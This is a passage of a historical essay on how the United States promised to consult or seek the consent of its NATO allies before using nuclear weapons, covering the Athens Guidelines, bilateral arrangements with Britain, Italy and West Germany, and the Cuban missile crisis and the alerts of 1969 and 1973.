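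The risk of a leak gives some substance to the exception for "circumstances". Once a request had gone to more than a dozen capitals, a President would have had good reason to fear that Moscow knew about it. But a leak could also have helped NATO. The purpose of its first nuclear strike was to persuade Soviet leaders to stop, and news that the allies were discussing one might have been enough to persuade them. A leak would have done the most harm if the strike depended on surprise for its military effect.

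### What the exercises tested

NATO rehearsed the procedure regularly from the mid-1970s. In the 1975 exercise WINTEX-75, SACEUR and his counterpart for the Atlantic sent the Defence Planning Committee a few warnings and requests. The Military Committee gave its views, the Defence Planning Committee held a discussion, and the Secretary General passed the results to the nuclear powers. In London a mock Cabinet read the messages and sent instructions to the British ambassador.

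American officials worried about how long warnings and requests took to get from the commanders to the Committee and the capitals. The remedy was for commanders to send a warning, known as a Whiskey message, before each request for selective release, known as a Romeo message. This gave governments longer to think, but only if the commander could foresee that he would need nuclear weapons. If the front collapsed suddenly, the warning might have arrived only just before the request.

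The West German ambassador complained that his government had taken part at a high level while others had not, and he doubted the value of such an exercise. An American review of WINTEX-77, two years later, found too much military and too little political play. The players tended to skip "the complicated procedures and weighty decisions" involved in taking fifteen countries to war at the same time.

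Able Archer 83, in November 1983, practised the move from conventional to nuclear operations without any of NATO's political authorities. It was meant to ensure that commanders and staffs could carry out a nuclear order once they received it. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, in most of NATO's nuclear exercises either military personnel played the politicians or the officials taking part would not have made the decision on nuclear use in a real crisis.

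NATO therefore learned from the exercises roughly how fast its messages moved, but almost nothing about how long a real government would argue. An officer playing a prime minister has no coalition partner threatening to resign and no voters living near the target. He also knows that the exercise cannot continue to its nuclear phase without approval. In its study of demolition munitions, NATO had found it impossible to quantify how long a political leader would need to decide, and that delay was still largely untested in 1983.

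### After the Cold War

Most of this machinery lost its purpose when the Soviet threat disappeared. NATO announced in 1999 that it had ended its standing peacetime nuclear plans. Kamp wrote in November 2025 that the alliance had largely forgotten the concepts it had painstakingly developed and had no agreed nuclear strategy. He finds that NATO did not seriously work out a strategic response even in the autumn of 2022, when there were concrete signs that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The United States threatened Russia with "catastrophic consequences" and hinted at a conventional response. In 2023 the allies agreed to modernise their nuclear capability and update their planning, but Kamp regards this as mainly military work.

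Kamp wants NATO to use the Cold War rules as the basis for new ones. He argues that the allies no longer need to decide quickly on nuclear escalation, because Russia lacks the conventional superiority that the Soviet Union had. NATO could fight for as long as possible without nuclear weapons, and would probably consider them only if Russia had used one against an ally or was about to.

If he is right, the Athens categories now fit badly. They promised the allies the least consultation in the event of a nuclear attack, because everyone imagined a massive attack that left no time to talk. After a Russian strike on a single port, NATO might have several days to decide how to respond, and the allies would have good reason to expect to be consulted.

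The Nuclear Planning Group would now prepare any new rules. According to *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*, a history of the Group's public statements, it began with only seven members at a time and opened to all the allies in 1979. France has never taken part. The Group published a communiqué after each meeting of defence ministers until June 2007. During the Cold War it dealt only with peacetime policy, and on its fiftieth anniversary, in 2017, NATO still described it as a consultative body through which all the allies influence nuclear policy.

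A rule requiring the Group's approval for NATO's nuclear missions would sound like the veto that Washington refused in 1969. It is compatible with national control only if it applies to missions the alliance carries out as NATO, such as those using Belgian or Italian aircraft to carry American bombs. An ally that objected could ground its own aircraft. The President could still order a strike by American forces, through the same general who serves as SACEUR.

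## Stronger promises made to single allies

An ally that hosted American weapons, or supplied the crews to fire them, could bargain with Washington outside NATO's procedures. Several did, and the United States accepted that it could not fire certain weapons without the agreement of Britain or Italy. The Athens Guidelines gave allies no such veto. But Britain's veto covered only part of the American arsenal, and for the rest Britain had a promise about as loose as the one made to all allies at Athens. The four questions about trigger, judge, knowledge and effect help explain why some of these promises were firmer than others.

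### Britain's lost veto

Britain once had a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which governed their joint wartime work on the bomb, the two countries promised not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent". The clause covered any such use and had no exception for lack of time.

This veto is also the only promise in this section that applied to an actual nuclear attack. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, American officials informed the British of their decision to bomb Japan before Hiroshima, and the British did not object. It is debatable whether an objection would have changed the decision, so even this case does not show whether the veto could have constrained the United States.

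An annex to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) explains how Britain lost its right of consent. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy, particularly Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, were very disturbed by the consent clause and pressed for its removal. American negotiators made removing it one of their main aims, and an arrangement of 7 January 1948 ended the commitment. Robert Lovett, a senior State Department official at the time, later said that a main reason for the new arrangement was "to kill the Quebec agreement" (quoted in Jones, *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, 2011).

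The question came up again during the Korean War. Truman's answers at a press conference on 30 November 1950 left the impression that he was actively considering using the bomb in China, and Attlee went to Washington within days. An American briefing paper predicted that the British would want consultation and probably a right of agreement, and advised against any commitment that restricted the United States.

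On 7 December Truman went further than that advice. He told Attlee that the two governments had always been partners in the matter and that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Consultation would therefore come early, before he even considered a strike. But he refused to write the promise down, and the State Department kept only one copy of Jessup's note of it.

Truman's promise to consult Attlee lasted about a day. On 8 December Truman's advisers drafted two sentences for the communiqué, which the British accepted, expressing only a hope that the bomb would never be needed and a desire to keep Attlee informed of developments that might change the situation. American officials then asked the British to delete Truman's original words from their minutes, saying that the President had corrected himself. The British deleted them from the copy they gave the Americans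 but kept them in their own.

In March 1953 the British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, asked the new Eisenhower administration for the same private assurance. The State Department's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953) records that he wanted neither publicity nor a veto. Gordon Arneson, the department's atomic energy adviser, said that Truman's words had never bound the United States, and Eden agreed. Dulles said that Washington would wish to consult Britain "to the extent that time and circumstances permitted" on situations that might lead to general war. He was using the qualifier nine years before Athens, and he attached it to a wish rather than a promise.

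Three days later Eisenhower told Eden that if tension rose or war threatened, the United States would take "every possible step to consult with Britain and our other allies". He repeated this in a 1960 letter to Macmillan but asked the British not to make it public, so the other allies, who had not seen the assurance, could hardly hold him to it. By 1975 the two governments had a written memorandum of their understandings, which Clift (1975), in *Wilson Visit*, attached to a White House briefing. It summarised Eisenhower's assurance as a promise to consult the British before using nuclear weapons anywhere, "if possible". The President would decide whether consultation was possible, and he could still ignore the British answer.

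### Joint decision on British soil

Britain got a much stronger promise about the American forces on its own territory. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill publicly confirmed that both governments had to agree before American forces used the bases in an emergency. The two governments were to decide together in the light of "the circumstances prevailing at the time". Unlike the Athens qualifier, this wording did not let either government cite circumstances as a reason for not asking the other. The rule was also not limited to nuclear weapons. Macmillan told Parliament in May 1960 that it covered any use of the bases in an emergency (Hansard, 1960).

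This was the background when Tom Driberg questioned the government on 16 May 1962. According to Hansard (1962), he first asked it to reaffirm that no American aircraft based in Britain could be used without a joint decision. Watkinson replied that nothing at Athens had altered that agreement. Driberg then asked whether this was consistent with a recent statement that the President had exclusive discretion over any nuclear weapon anywhere. That led to the exchange over whether consulting as far as time allowed was the same as making a joint decision.

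The Athens promise differed from the arrangements for American bases in Britain, and Watkinson's answer kept them separate. Both governments had to agree before an American bomber in England could be used, but the President alone could decide to use one in Nebraska. British ministers kept to this distinction. In December 1980 David Alton, a Liberal member, asked who would decide whether time and circumstances permitted consultation on cruise missiles. According to Hansard (1980), Francis Pym, the Defence Secretary, repeated the Athens promise and declined to give details. He then pointed to the separate arrangements for the bases, without saying who would decide.

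For several years the British and American governments had no agreed way of reaching a joint decision. Jones (2024), in *A matter of joint decision*, finds that the procedure grew out of Britain's need to write its own rules for nuclear retaliation, and that Parliament pressed the government for an agreement with the Americans. Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean of the Foreign Office settled the terms in June 1958. Under the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), the two leaders would "speak personally with each other" before the President authorised the American forces in Britain to attack. If Washington received early warning of a Soviet attack, it would already have sent the intelligence and its assessment to the Joint Intelligence Committee in London, so the Prime Minister would not have relied on the President's account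 alone.

A British planning paper from the same talks, *Aide Memoire*, warned that radar might give the two leaders as little as forty minutes to decide, so London and Washington designed a procedure with as little delay as possible. The published text has no clause allowing either leader to go ahead alone if time ran out, though censors have removed several paragraphs. The procedure shows that Washington would share even a very urgent decision when it had to. It does not prove that NATO could have dropped its own exception for lack of time, because fifteen governments could not have agreed in forty minutes, as two leaders with a telephone could.

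The agreement had large gaps. It did not apply to American forces outside Britain, and the United States kept the right to move its air force units from British bases to bases elsewhere. If warned of an attack, the head of Strategic Air Command could send his alert bombers towards their targets before anyone had spoken to London, although they could not pass a set line without further orders.

The understanding was harder to apply to submarines. American Polaris submarines used Holy Loch in Scotland, and in 1965 President Johnson and Prime Minister Harold Wilson revised the understanding to include forces assigned to any NATO commander, but only in Britain or British territorial waters. An amendment of January 1975 stated that everything else fell under the looser promise to consult if possible. A submarine from Holy Loch was therefore no longer subject to joint decision once it left British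 waters. Within those limits, the agreement even covered American nuclear weapons kept in Britain for Dutch anti-submarine aircraft, which presumably gave three governments a chance to stop their use.

Britain and the United States dealt with the problem of time differently on Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean with an American base. Anything beyond routine use of the base required a joint decision. In February 1974 the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, promised Nixon he would answer any unusual request very quickly, and Nixon promised to consult as early as possible. Heath's promise made an exception for lack of time less necessary. But this was a private understanding between the two men. Within a year both had left office, and Clift was advising the White House to have the new British government confirm it.

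### Canada, Italy and Norway

Canada had leverage because American bombers would need its airspace, and perhaps its bases, to reach the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s Washington wanted Canada's permission in advance. The Canadians feared that American nuclear use in Asia would grow into a world war and would not give blanket permission, even for a Soviet attack on American forces anywhere in the world. But they were willing to do without consultation, or even notification, if the Soviet Union attacked North America or a NATO member.

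In this case Canada, as the host, decided for itself when it did not need to be asked for consent. The result resembled the Athens categories. American officials tried to avoid having to ask for consent. They proposed regular talks on world situations that might lead to nuclear use, so that each government would know the other's views beforehand. The talks would be "informal and exploratory" and commit neither government, so Ottawa could give its views early but would have no power over the decision itself.

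Italy asked for and received a stronger guarantee than the Athens Guidelines would offer. The Jupiter missiles that the United States placed there had a dual key, and in 1961 the Italian government wanted the same arrangement for every nuclear weapon on its soil. American officials first offered a vague formula, under which commanders would use the weapons according to SACEUR's procedures and NATO's approved plans. The Italians were not satisfied, and the United States agreed to their request, as the American embassy reported in January 1962. Four months before Athens, Italy therefore already had a physical means of refusing nuclear use. The weapons could not be fired without Italian action, so the Italian government did not need to persuade the President that there was time to consult.

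Norway had no such means. In response to its 1960 request, Norstad assured it only that commanders would seek its approval as far as practicable, and a commander would have judged what was practicable. Norway had as strong a moral claim as any ally, since the explosions would have been on its land, but it did not host the weapons and had no key to withhold.

### West Germany and three nuclear powers

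West Germany hosted more of NATO's preparations for nuclear war than any other ally, and its territory was the most likely battlefield. In 1967 the West German government asked the United States for immediate notice whenever SACEUR requested the selective release of nuclear weapons for use from or on German soil. It also wanted joint consultations before any release and to confirm any selective strike by German units acting on SACEUR's orders.

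The first request dealt with a weakness of the Athens promise, which did not specify when an ally would learn that a decision was coming. If Bonn was told when SACEUR made his request, it would hear while the President was still deciding. The two governments reached a consultation agreement under Johnson, but the Germans evidently did not think it settled the matter, because under Nixon they were still asking for reassurance that they would have a chance to influence the release decision.

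In 1971 Bonn made a separate agreement with Britain about British nuclear weapons stored in Germany. The Prime Minister had to "consult directly with" the Chancellor before releasing them but, as under the Athens Guidelines, did not need his agreement. Britain could release them only under NATO's agreed strategy and SACEUR's command. The Athens Guidelines excused the nuclear powers from consulting anyone if there was too little time, but the 1971 agreement required the two leaders to talk to each other even if events ruled out consultation in NATO. The Chancellor therefore had a firmer right to be heard.

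France promised Bonn much less. In 1974 it deployed Pluton, a nuclear missile with such a short range that France would probably have fired it at Soviet forces inside West Germany. The Germans wanted arrangements like those they had with Washington and London, but for more than a decade they did not get them. In February 1986, President François Mitterrand promised to consult them about using France's tactical nuclear weapons against targets on German territory. French leaders wanted no limits on their freedom to decide, however, and when the Cold War ended the two governments had still not worked out how the consultation would happen. France could fire the missiles from its own soil with its own crews, so it did not need West German help to use them.

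### The cruise missiles of 1983

In December 1979 NATO decided to station American cruise missiles in Europe, some of them in Britain. The British government considered and rejected a dual key at the time (Hansard, 1983). The argument revived as the missiles' arrival neared. Critics pointed to Thor, an earlier missile on British soil that had a dual key. The Defence Secretary, Michael Heseltine, answered that Britain had owned and operated Thor, while the United States would own and operate the cruise missiles (Hansard, 1983). Some 35 Conservative members nevertheless signed a motion calling for a British key.

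Margaret Thatcher and four senior ministers discussed on 8 March 1983 whether Britain should ask for a key to the American cruise missiles. The UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983) gives their reasons for deciding against it. NATO wanted the missiles partly to tie the United States more firmly to Europe's defence, and demanding a key would suggest that Britain mainly wanted to hold the Americans back. It might also damage American cooperation on Trident, the submarine missile that Britain was buying. Italy would want a key too. West Germany had accepted missiles only if another European country took them on similar terms, and its domestic politics ruled out even an indirect share in controlling a weapon that could reach the Soviet Union. If Britain and Italy both had keys, the whole plan to base the missiles in Europe might collapse.

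Host countries therefore could not use their leverage freely. Britain could have threatened to refuse the missiles, but it needed Trident, and Washington worried that any concession to London would set a precedent. Lawrence Eagleburger, the American negotiator, was already uneasy that British ministers were saying "joint control" in public when the wording of the agreement was "joint decision".

The missiles' launchers gave host governments another kind of leverage. The launchers were vulnerable on their bases, so in a crisis crews would drive them to dispersed firing sites. Britain wanted a joint decision before the launchers left. The Americans objected that firing a weapon required the highest political authority, but moving it to safety was a matter for the commander. NATO's alert procedures would normally involve the British government first, but SACEUR could order the launchers out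 on his own authority if he judged that their survival required it.

British ministers described their rights under those procedures inconsistently. The minutes of 8 March state that the government would be "consulted" before dispersal. On 28 March, according to the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), Heseltine said that the proposed procedures would require the government's "prior consent". The final agreement, signed in May, did not resolve the difference and left dispersal to "agreed NATO procedures".

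Heseltine also wanted more British troops around the missiles. He proposed adding about 200 men of the RAF Regiment, the air force's ground troops, to the 220 already promised, which would bring the British share of the force to as much as two-thirds. Ministers thought the missiles could not leave their bases without the active help of British personnel. Britain had a formal right to a joint decision, but the government was not going to rely on the Americans to keep it informed. Heseltine suggested that the RAF officer with the missiles, and the ministry's police at the gates, should report any dispersal at once so that London could try to have the order changed. The Americans would not be told of these instructions.

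The North Atlantic Assembly's 1985 report described this kind of influence as "an effective potential veto" for host governments, because moving launchers to firing areas outside the base required the cooperation of national authorities. A host without a British-style agreement could have used this veto by withholding its soldiers and police. The veto was unreliable, since crews could also fire from inside the base, and a commander who feared obstruction might have told them to do so.

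Britain was also promised a joint decision. Burr (2021), in *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*, explains that Thatcher's government updated the 1958 agreement to cover the cruise missiles and placate MPs who wanted a dual key. On 12 May she told Parliament that no nuclear weapon would be fired from British territory, on or off the bases, without the Prime Minister's agreement (Hansard, 1983). She told a Conservative MP that the arrangements were "tantamount to a veto" (*MT letter to Peter Lilley MP*).

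### What Washington could do without

The United States made its firmest promises about weapons it could not use without the other country's territory or crews. It mattered much less whether an ally was the target or had the most to lose. This explains why Britain and Italy received the firmest promises and Norway the weakest. It also explains West Germany's long wait in Paris.

West Germany's agreement with Washington fits this pattern less well. No ally supplied more of what the Americans needed, yet West Germany obtained only a right to be heard on the use of American weapons, without a general veto. This was partly because it feared that a veto would cause delay, and so did not want one. It also depended on the Americans for its defence, which gave it little leverage from threatening to evict them.

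Even the British veto covered only weapons based in Britain. Ministers acknowledged in March 1983 that a President who expected London to refuse could use many other weapons under sole American control. They also thought the missiles in Britain were unlikely to be used in a first strike. A Prime Minister could have blocked launches from Britain and still been unable to prevent a nuclear war that destroyed the country. America's need for British help in a general war may have given London more influence than any single base did. Jones's study of the early 1950s finds that American leaders recognised an overriding need for allied support, which gave British views some power to restrain them.

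No President ordered a nuclear strike after 1945, so how these arrangements would have worked is guesswork. In July 1983 a British minister would not tell Parliament the shortest time in which the two governments could reach a joint decision, according to Hansard (1983). It is also unclear what an American commander in England would have done with a valid order from Washington and no word from London. Thatcher's ministers saw this problem and discussed sending the Prime Minister's assent to the base through a separate British channel, so that an order to fire would not be valid until the assent arrived. The March minutes describe this only as something that "might be possible".

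## What the allies were told in the crises of 1962 to 1973

No President ordered a nuclear strike while the Athens promise was in force, so nobody knows whether one would have kept it. The closest evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a secret American alert in October 1969, an agreement with Moscow in June 1973 and a worldwide alert four months later. Each time, Washington made a decision that bore on the risk of nuclear war, and most of the allies had no say in it beforehand.

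A government may fail to consult its allies because it lacks time or because it wants to keep a secret. The words "time and circumstances permitting" could excuse both, but secrecy is more of a choice than a lack of time. It also matters whether Washington was hiding something from Moscow or from the allies themselves.

### What an alert or a blockade can show

The Athens promise to consult covered only the use of nuclear weapons, so Washington could order a blockade or an alert, or make an agreement with Moscow about future talks, without breaking it. Allies who complained had to appeal to NATO's general undertakings to consult, which American officials did not regard as legally binding.

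These decisions can still show whether Washington talked to its allies when it had time, and how quickly ambassadors passed news to their governments. Much the same officials would have handled a nuclear decision, so their habits are some evidence of how they would have acted then.

These crises do not show how much a President would have consulted the allies before a nuclear strike. Unlike an alert, which he can cancel the next morning and may think too minor to raise with fourteen governments, a strike is irreversible. One from German soil would also probably have needed German cooperation. Both points suggest that he would have consulted more, but a leak before a strike could have done far more harm than a leak before a blockade, which suggests that he would have consulted less. It is hard to say which consideration would have mattered more.

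The setting would also have been different. NATO expected to decide whether to use nuclear weapons when its armies were already fighting a war in Europe and its ambassadors were presumably in constant session.

### Six days in October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American reconnaissance plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers began planning a response on 16 October, "almost from a standing start", as his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later wrote in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books. On 20 October Kennedy decided on a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. He announced it on television on 22 October, at 7 pm in Washington and midnight in Paris.

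Kennedy had six days to consult his allies. According to the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen in *Collective identity in a democratic community*, Rusk argued for consultation at the group's first meeting because the United States would put the allies at risk if it acted alone, especially by a sudden air strike. The group decided against consulting them.

Kennedy had a serious reason for secrecy, because if Moscow had learned that he knew about the missiles before he had settled on a response, it could have announced them itself or hurried to finish them. This explains why he did not tell fourteen allied governments, but it explains less well why he did not consult Macmillan alone. Risse-Kappen quotes a blunter explanation from Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's director of intelligence, who said that with the British and French governments involved and "all their hangups",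 "we would never have done it". On that account, Washington wanted to keep its allies from constraining its response as much as it wanted to hide its plans from Moscow.

Kennedy sent Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, to tell the French and the North Atlantic Council about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*, by a CIA officer who went with him, Acheson landed in France at about half past one in the morning on 22 October. Finletter, the American ambassador to NATO, met him at the airfield and was briefed in detail over lunch. De Gaulle received Acheson at about five in the afternoon. The Council did not meet until ten that night, so even on the last day Finletter knew many hours before his colleagues did.

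De Gaulle took the news well. He said that France could not object when a threatened country defended itself, according to the French record, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962). Kennedy had already made his decision, and de Gaulle appreciated his message "even though it is a notification and not a consultation". Acheson told him that only the French, British and West German governments were getting such notice.

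The other allies had two hours. Acheson read the Council a prepared text, and the ambassadors asked a few questions about the range and readiness of the missiles. Then André de Staercke, the Belgian ambassador, said he had heard on the radio that evening that Norstad had put all NATO forces on alert on his own authority, and he asked whether the Council did not exist for exactly such matters. The Dutch ambassador agreed and spoke of the need to consult even the small powers.

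The radio report was wrong. Norstad's chief of staff read out the actual message, which urged commanders to be vigilant and, at most, to step up intelligence work. Both ambassadors withdrew their complaints. The Dutchman then asked Acheson what he wanted them to do, and Acheson replied that he was only a private citizen and would offer no suggestions. De Staercke noticed that he had twenty minutes left to warn his government before Kennedy spoke, and he moved to adjourn.

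The ambassadors had protested about an alert that had not happened, not about the blockade they had just learned of. They apparently thought they had more right to be consulted on NATO's own forces than on the American navy in the Caribbean. Two hours' notice was also of little use. The Canadian ambassador, George Ignatieff, sent Ottawa an "Emergency" cable, now in the University of Toronto's *October 22, 1962*, but a cabinet could hardly have met and instructed its ambassador before the speech.

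In that speech, Kennedy said that if a nuclear missile from Cuba struck any country in the Western Hemisphere, the United States would make "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Five months earlier, at Athens, Washington had stated its intention to consult the Council about nuclear use anywhere in the world, if time permitted. Kennedy had not broken that pledge, because he had made a public threat and not given an order to fire. But he had committed himself in advance on a question about which the allies might have had views, and after a launch he could have listened to them only by delaying the response he had threatened. Acheson had part of the speech and read excerpts from it to the Council, so some ambassadors may have first heard this threat on the radio.

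At eleven the next morning, 23 October, the Council met in private. NATO's file list for *Military Planning for Berlin Emergency* shows that the Standing Group's representative made a statement on Berlin planning. On the same day he wrote to the Secretary General about a question from the Canadian delegation on the selective use of nuclear weapons. The question was timely because the Athens clauses were more likely to come into play in Germany than in Cuba. Acheson had told de Gaulle that the Russians might respond in Berlin, and a clash there was the kind of lesser attack for which the allies had obtained their firmest promise of consultation.

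### Costigliola and Risse-Kappen

In his 1995 article *Kennedy, the European Allies, and the Failure to Consult*, the historian Frank Costigliola faults Kennedy for not consulting the allies. *No Annihilation Without Representation* cites him when it calls the crisis an important example of consultation being "notable by its absence". Risse-Kappen concedes that Washington broke the rules of consultation in the first week, but argues that the allies had ample opportunity to influence American thinking in the second, and that concern for them shaped Kennedy's choices throughout.

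Risse-Kappen's argument relies on the theory that democratic governments see one another as members of a community and carry their domestic habits of persuasion and compromise into their alliances. On this theory, their leaders either ask the allies before deciding or anticipate what the allies would want. In *Cooperation among Democracies*, he also includes the use of domestic pressures as leverage among the ways Europeans influenced Washington. Influence in this sense is much broader than consultation, and much of his disagreement with Costigliola stems from that difference.

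There is fair evidence that Kennedy's advisers anticipated allied wishes. On 20 October McNamara listed the advantages of a blockade for the National Security Council, and according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), the first was that it would cause "the least trouble with our allies". Acheson told de Gaulle that Kennedy had decided against bombing the missiles partly because the European allies would have faced a high risk of reprisals, but Acheson was trying to win de Gaulle's support. McNamara's remark is better evidence because he was not speaking to an ally. Still, he had to guess what would cause trouble, since nobody had asked the allies.

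In the second week Kennedy did consult Britain, telephoning Macmillan almost daily. When Kennedy asked about invading Cuba, Macmillan strongly advised against it. He also urged Kennedy not to rush and asked whether the two sides could make a deal. The British ambassador in Washington took part in some of the President's deliberations. Risse-Kappen also credits the British with keeping American forces in Europe out of the general alert, which is probably the most concrete effect any ally had.

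The British probably did not change Kennedy's mind on anything larger. Risse-Kappen also doubts that they did, and thinks Macmillan reinforced a President who was already looking for a settlement. Because the two men agreed, their exchanges are a poor test of what consultation can do. France and West Germany supported American policy and, on his account, made little use of their opportunities. Many other allies seem mainly to have received information, such as the State Department's guidance of 24 October on Khrushchev's behaviour, which went to all the NATO allies, according to H-Diplo.

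The settlement is harder to fit into Risse-Kappen's argument. The United States had placed Jupiter missiles in Turkey under a 1957 NATO decision, and Kennedy considered trading them for the missiles in Cuba. Finletter advised against any such trade without Turkey's approval. The Turkish foreign ministry hinted to the American and British ambassadors that it might accept the missiles' removal after a suitable interval and in a general NATO context. On 27 October Kennedy's advisers agreed that the missiles could not leave without Turkish consent.

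That evening Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and Attorney General, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States was prepared to remove the missiles in Turkey if Moscow kept the bargain secret. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the promise hedged, which may have left some room to persuade Turkey. Risse-Kappen treats the earlier soundings as part of the discussion among allies that produced the solution. But openly discussing a hint of later withdrawal in NATO did not amount to consenting to a secret trade with Moscow.

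Robert Kennedy said the deal to remove the Jupiter missiles had to stay secret to protect the unity of the alliance. Washington was therefore hiding from its allies a deal that the Soviet Union knew about. The promise to consult before nuclear use did not cover the removal of weapons, but at Athens the United States had also undertaken to keep supplying the nuclear weapons NATO needed and to work with the allies on the basic arrangements for them. American officials considered the Jupiters obsolete, so they could argue that NATO did not need them, but they could hardly claim to have worked out the removal with the allies.

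At a special NATO meeting in Paris on 28 October, the members unanimously opposed a planned American military intervention in Cuba, according to the catalogue summary of a US government document, *Conversations with Jean Monnet, Charles Bohlen, Eldridge Durbrow, Thomas Finletter, Robert Button*. The summary also reports that Lemnitzer said the plans did not include nuclear weapons. Khrushchev accepted the settlement that day, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to go ahead despite the allies' opposition. In November, George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, briefed the Council on the history of the crisis and the removal of the Soviet missiles. Finletter reported an "excellent effect" in *Telegram Polto 577 from Paris, November 20*, but by then the Council could only comment on the outcome.

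Costigliola is more convincing about consultation, except on Britain in the second week of the crisis. Kennedy chose the blockade before any ally could comment, and Risse-Kappen does not dispute this. Risse-Kappen does show that an American president could worry about Berlin almost as if it were an American city. Such concern may save an ally, but only if the President guesses the ally's wishes correctly, which he is more likely to do if he asks.

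### The secret alert of October 1969

Early in October 1969 Nixon ordered a nuclear alert that he wanted Moscow, but not the allies, to notice. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reconstructs it from American military files. The Pentagon had a plan by 10 October. According to the National Security Archive, the operation lasted from 13 to 30 October and extended to Western Europe. American bombers went on higher alert, as many missile submarines as possible put to sea, and warships manoeuvred from the Mediterranean to the Sea of Japan. From 26 October, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew circuits over eastern Alaska.

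The reason was Vietnam. Nixon believed Moscow could make North Vietnam more cooperative at the peace talks, and he hoped Soviet leaders would put pressure on Hanoi if they thought he might do anything to end the war. He called this his "madman theory". The planners therefore looked for steps that Soviet intelligence would detect but the American and allied publics would not. If the press found out, military spokesmen could say only that they did not comment on readiness tests.

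Nothing about the operation reached the mass media until the early 1980s, when the journalist Seymour Hersh described it in a book. Some allied officers may have noticed unusual activity before then, but their American colleagues could have told them little, because even the senior American commanders did not know the reason for it. Those commanders included SACEUR, in his American role, so he could not have explained the alert to the Council if it had asked.

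General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was not much better informed. He told Laird in a letter of 6 November that he could not easily measure the operation's success because "the objectives of the test are unknown" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, 2011). The CIA had reported on 27 October that it saw no sign of acute Soviet concern.

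Nixon had time to tell the allies about the alert. No enemy had moved, he chose the date himself, and the alert ran for more than two weeks. He was not hiding the military activity from Moscow either, because the plan depended on Soviet intelligence seeing it. He may have feared that an ally would tell the Soviets the alert was a bluff, which would have ruined it. That is a real reason for secrecy, and a President could honestly have called it a "circumstance."

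The Athens promise did not apply, because Nixon was staging a threat and apparently did not intend to fire anything. The operation still exposed the allies to some risk. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge it both ineffective and dangerous. Pentagon planners had rejected extra reconnaissance flights around the Soviet Union for fear of an incident. If Soviet forces in Germany had responded with their own alert, the allies would have entered a crisis, and given any advice, without knowing that Washington had started it.

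### The agreement with Moscow in June 1973

On 22 June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement on preventing nuclear war, which promised Moscow "urgent consultations". The negotiators had no emergency to deal with, but the allies still had to press for an account of Kissinger's visit to Brezhnev that spring. In a message of 16 May, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Rumsfeld warned Kissinger that the Council wanted a briefing and that journalists were asking whether it had received one. Rumsfeld briefed the ambassadors on 21 May from points written by Kissinger's staff. Some ambassadors were worried by reports that Kissinger and Brezhnev had discussed a timetable for the coming European security conference and for talks on troop reductions.

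A month then remained before the signing, enough time to show the short text to every ally, not only Britain. Shortly before the signing, Kissinger said that the United States had been scrupulously consulting its European allies whenever its dealings with other great powers directly affected them. Kirgis observes in *NATO Consultations as a Component of National Decisionmaking* that Kissinger's definition of consultation did not always match the allies'. Most of them would have called it informing, and many were not even informed of this agreement in good time.

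Secrecy is again the better explanation, though the motive may have been convenience. Every additional government would have wanted changes, and American negotiators would have had to take each change back to Moscow. They could defend the secrecy as the ordinary way to get a difficult agreement signed.

The Athens promise did not strictly apply, since nobody was proposing to use a nuclear weapon, but the two commitments overlapped. The duty to consult Moscow began when there was a risk of nuclear war, which would normally come before anyone proposed to use nuclear weapons and so triggered the duty to consult the allies. In a European crisis, Washington could therefore have been obliged to consult the Soviet Union before its allies. Nothing stopped it from speaking to both, and the allies would have benefited from talks that prevented a nuclear war. But they had reason to fear a settlement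 made without them, since the two powers had just negotiated a text that way.

### The alert of 25 October 1973

Four months later the allies had a new complaint, this time over the war that began when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. According to the Nixon Foundation (2014), which is sympathetic to the President, Kissinger helped arrange a ceasefire, but when he returned to Washington on the night of 23 October he learned that it had broken down and that the Israeli army was threatening to destroy Egypt's Third Army. On 24 October Moscow pressed for Soviet and American forces to go to the region, and a letter from Brezhnev raised the fear that Soviet troops would go alone.

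In the early morning of 25 October, Kissinger and Secretary of Defense Schlesinger put American forces on DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness, to deter a Soviet intervention. The National Security Archive notes that the news soon reached the national media. Its collection on the war records that allied ambassadors complained to Rumsfeld in the Council about receiving no advance notice.

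This is the only one of the four cases in which lack of time is a good explanation. Only hours passed between Brezhnev's letter and the alert. It was the middle of the night in Europe, and ambassadors would have needed instructions from their ministers. If Soviet aircraft were about to leave for Egypt, a debate among fifteen governments could have made the alert pointless.

But Washington could have informed the allies even without time to consult them. Sending a message to the NATO capitals with the order to the forces would have delayed nothing. Secrecy is a weak excuse, because Washington wanted Moscow to see the alert. Probably nobody in the White House that night thought of the allies as people who needed to know.

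The allies' questions might have been useful. Kirgis reports that some responsible American officials assessed the Soviet threat differently from Kissinger, who assessed it differently from Nixon. The case for acting without consultation depended on how urgent the threat was, and the people judging that disagreed. An ally with its own intelligence on Soviet movements could have added something, even by telephone.

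The Athens promise did not strictly apply that night either, because nobody had requested nuclear use and NATO's consultation procedure had therefore not begun. American forces on allied soil could move closer to nuclear war before the procedure gave their hosts any right to be consulted.

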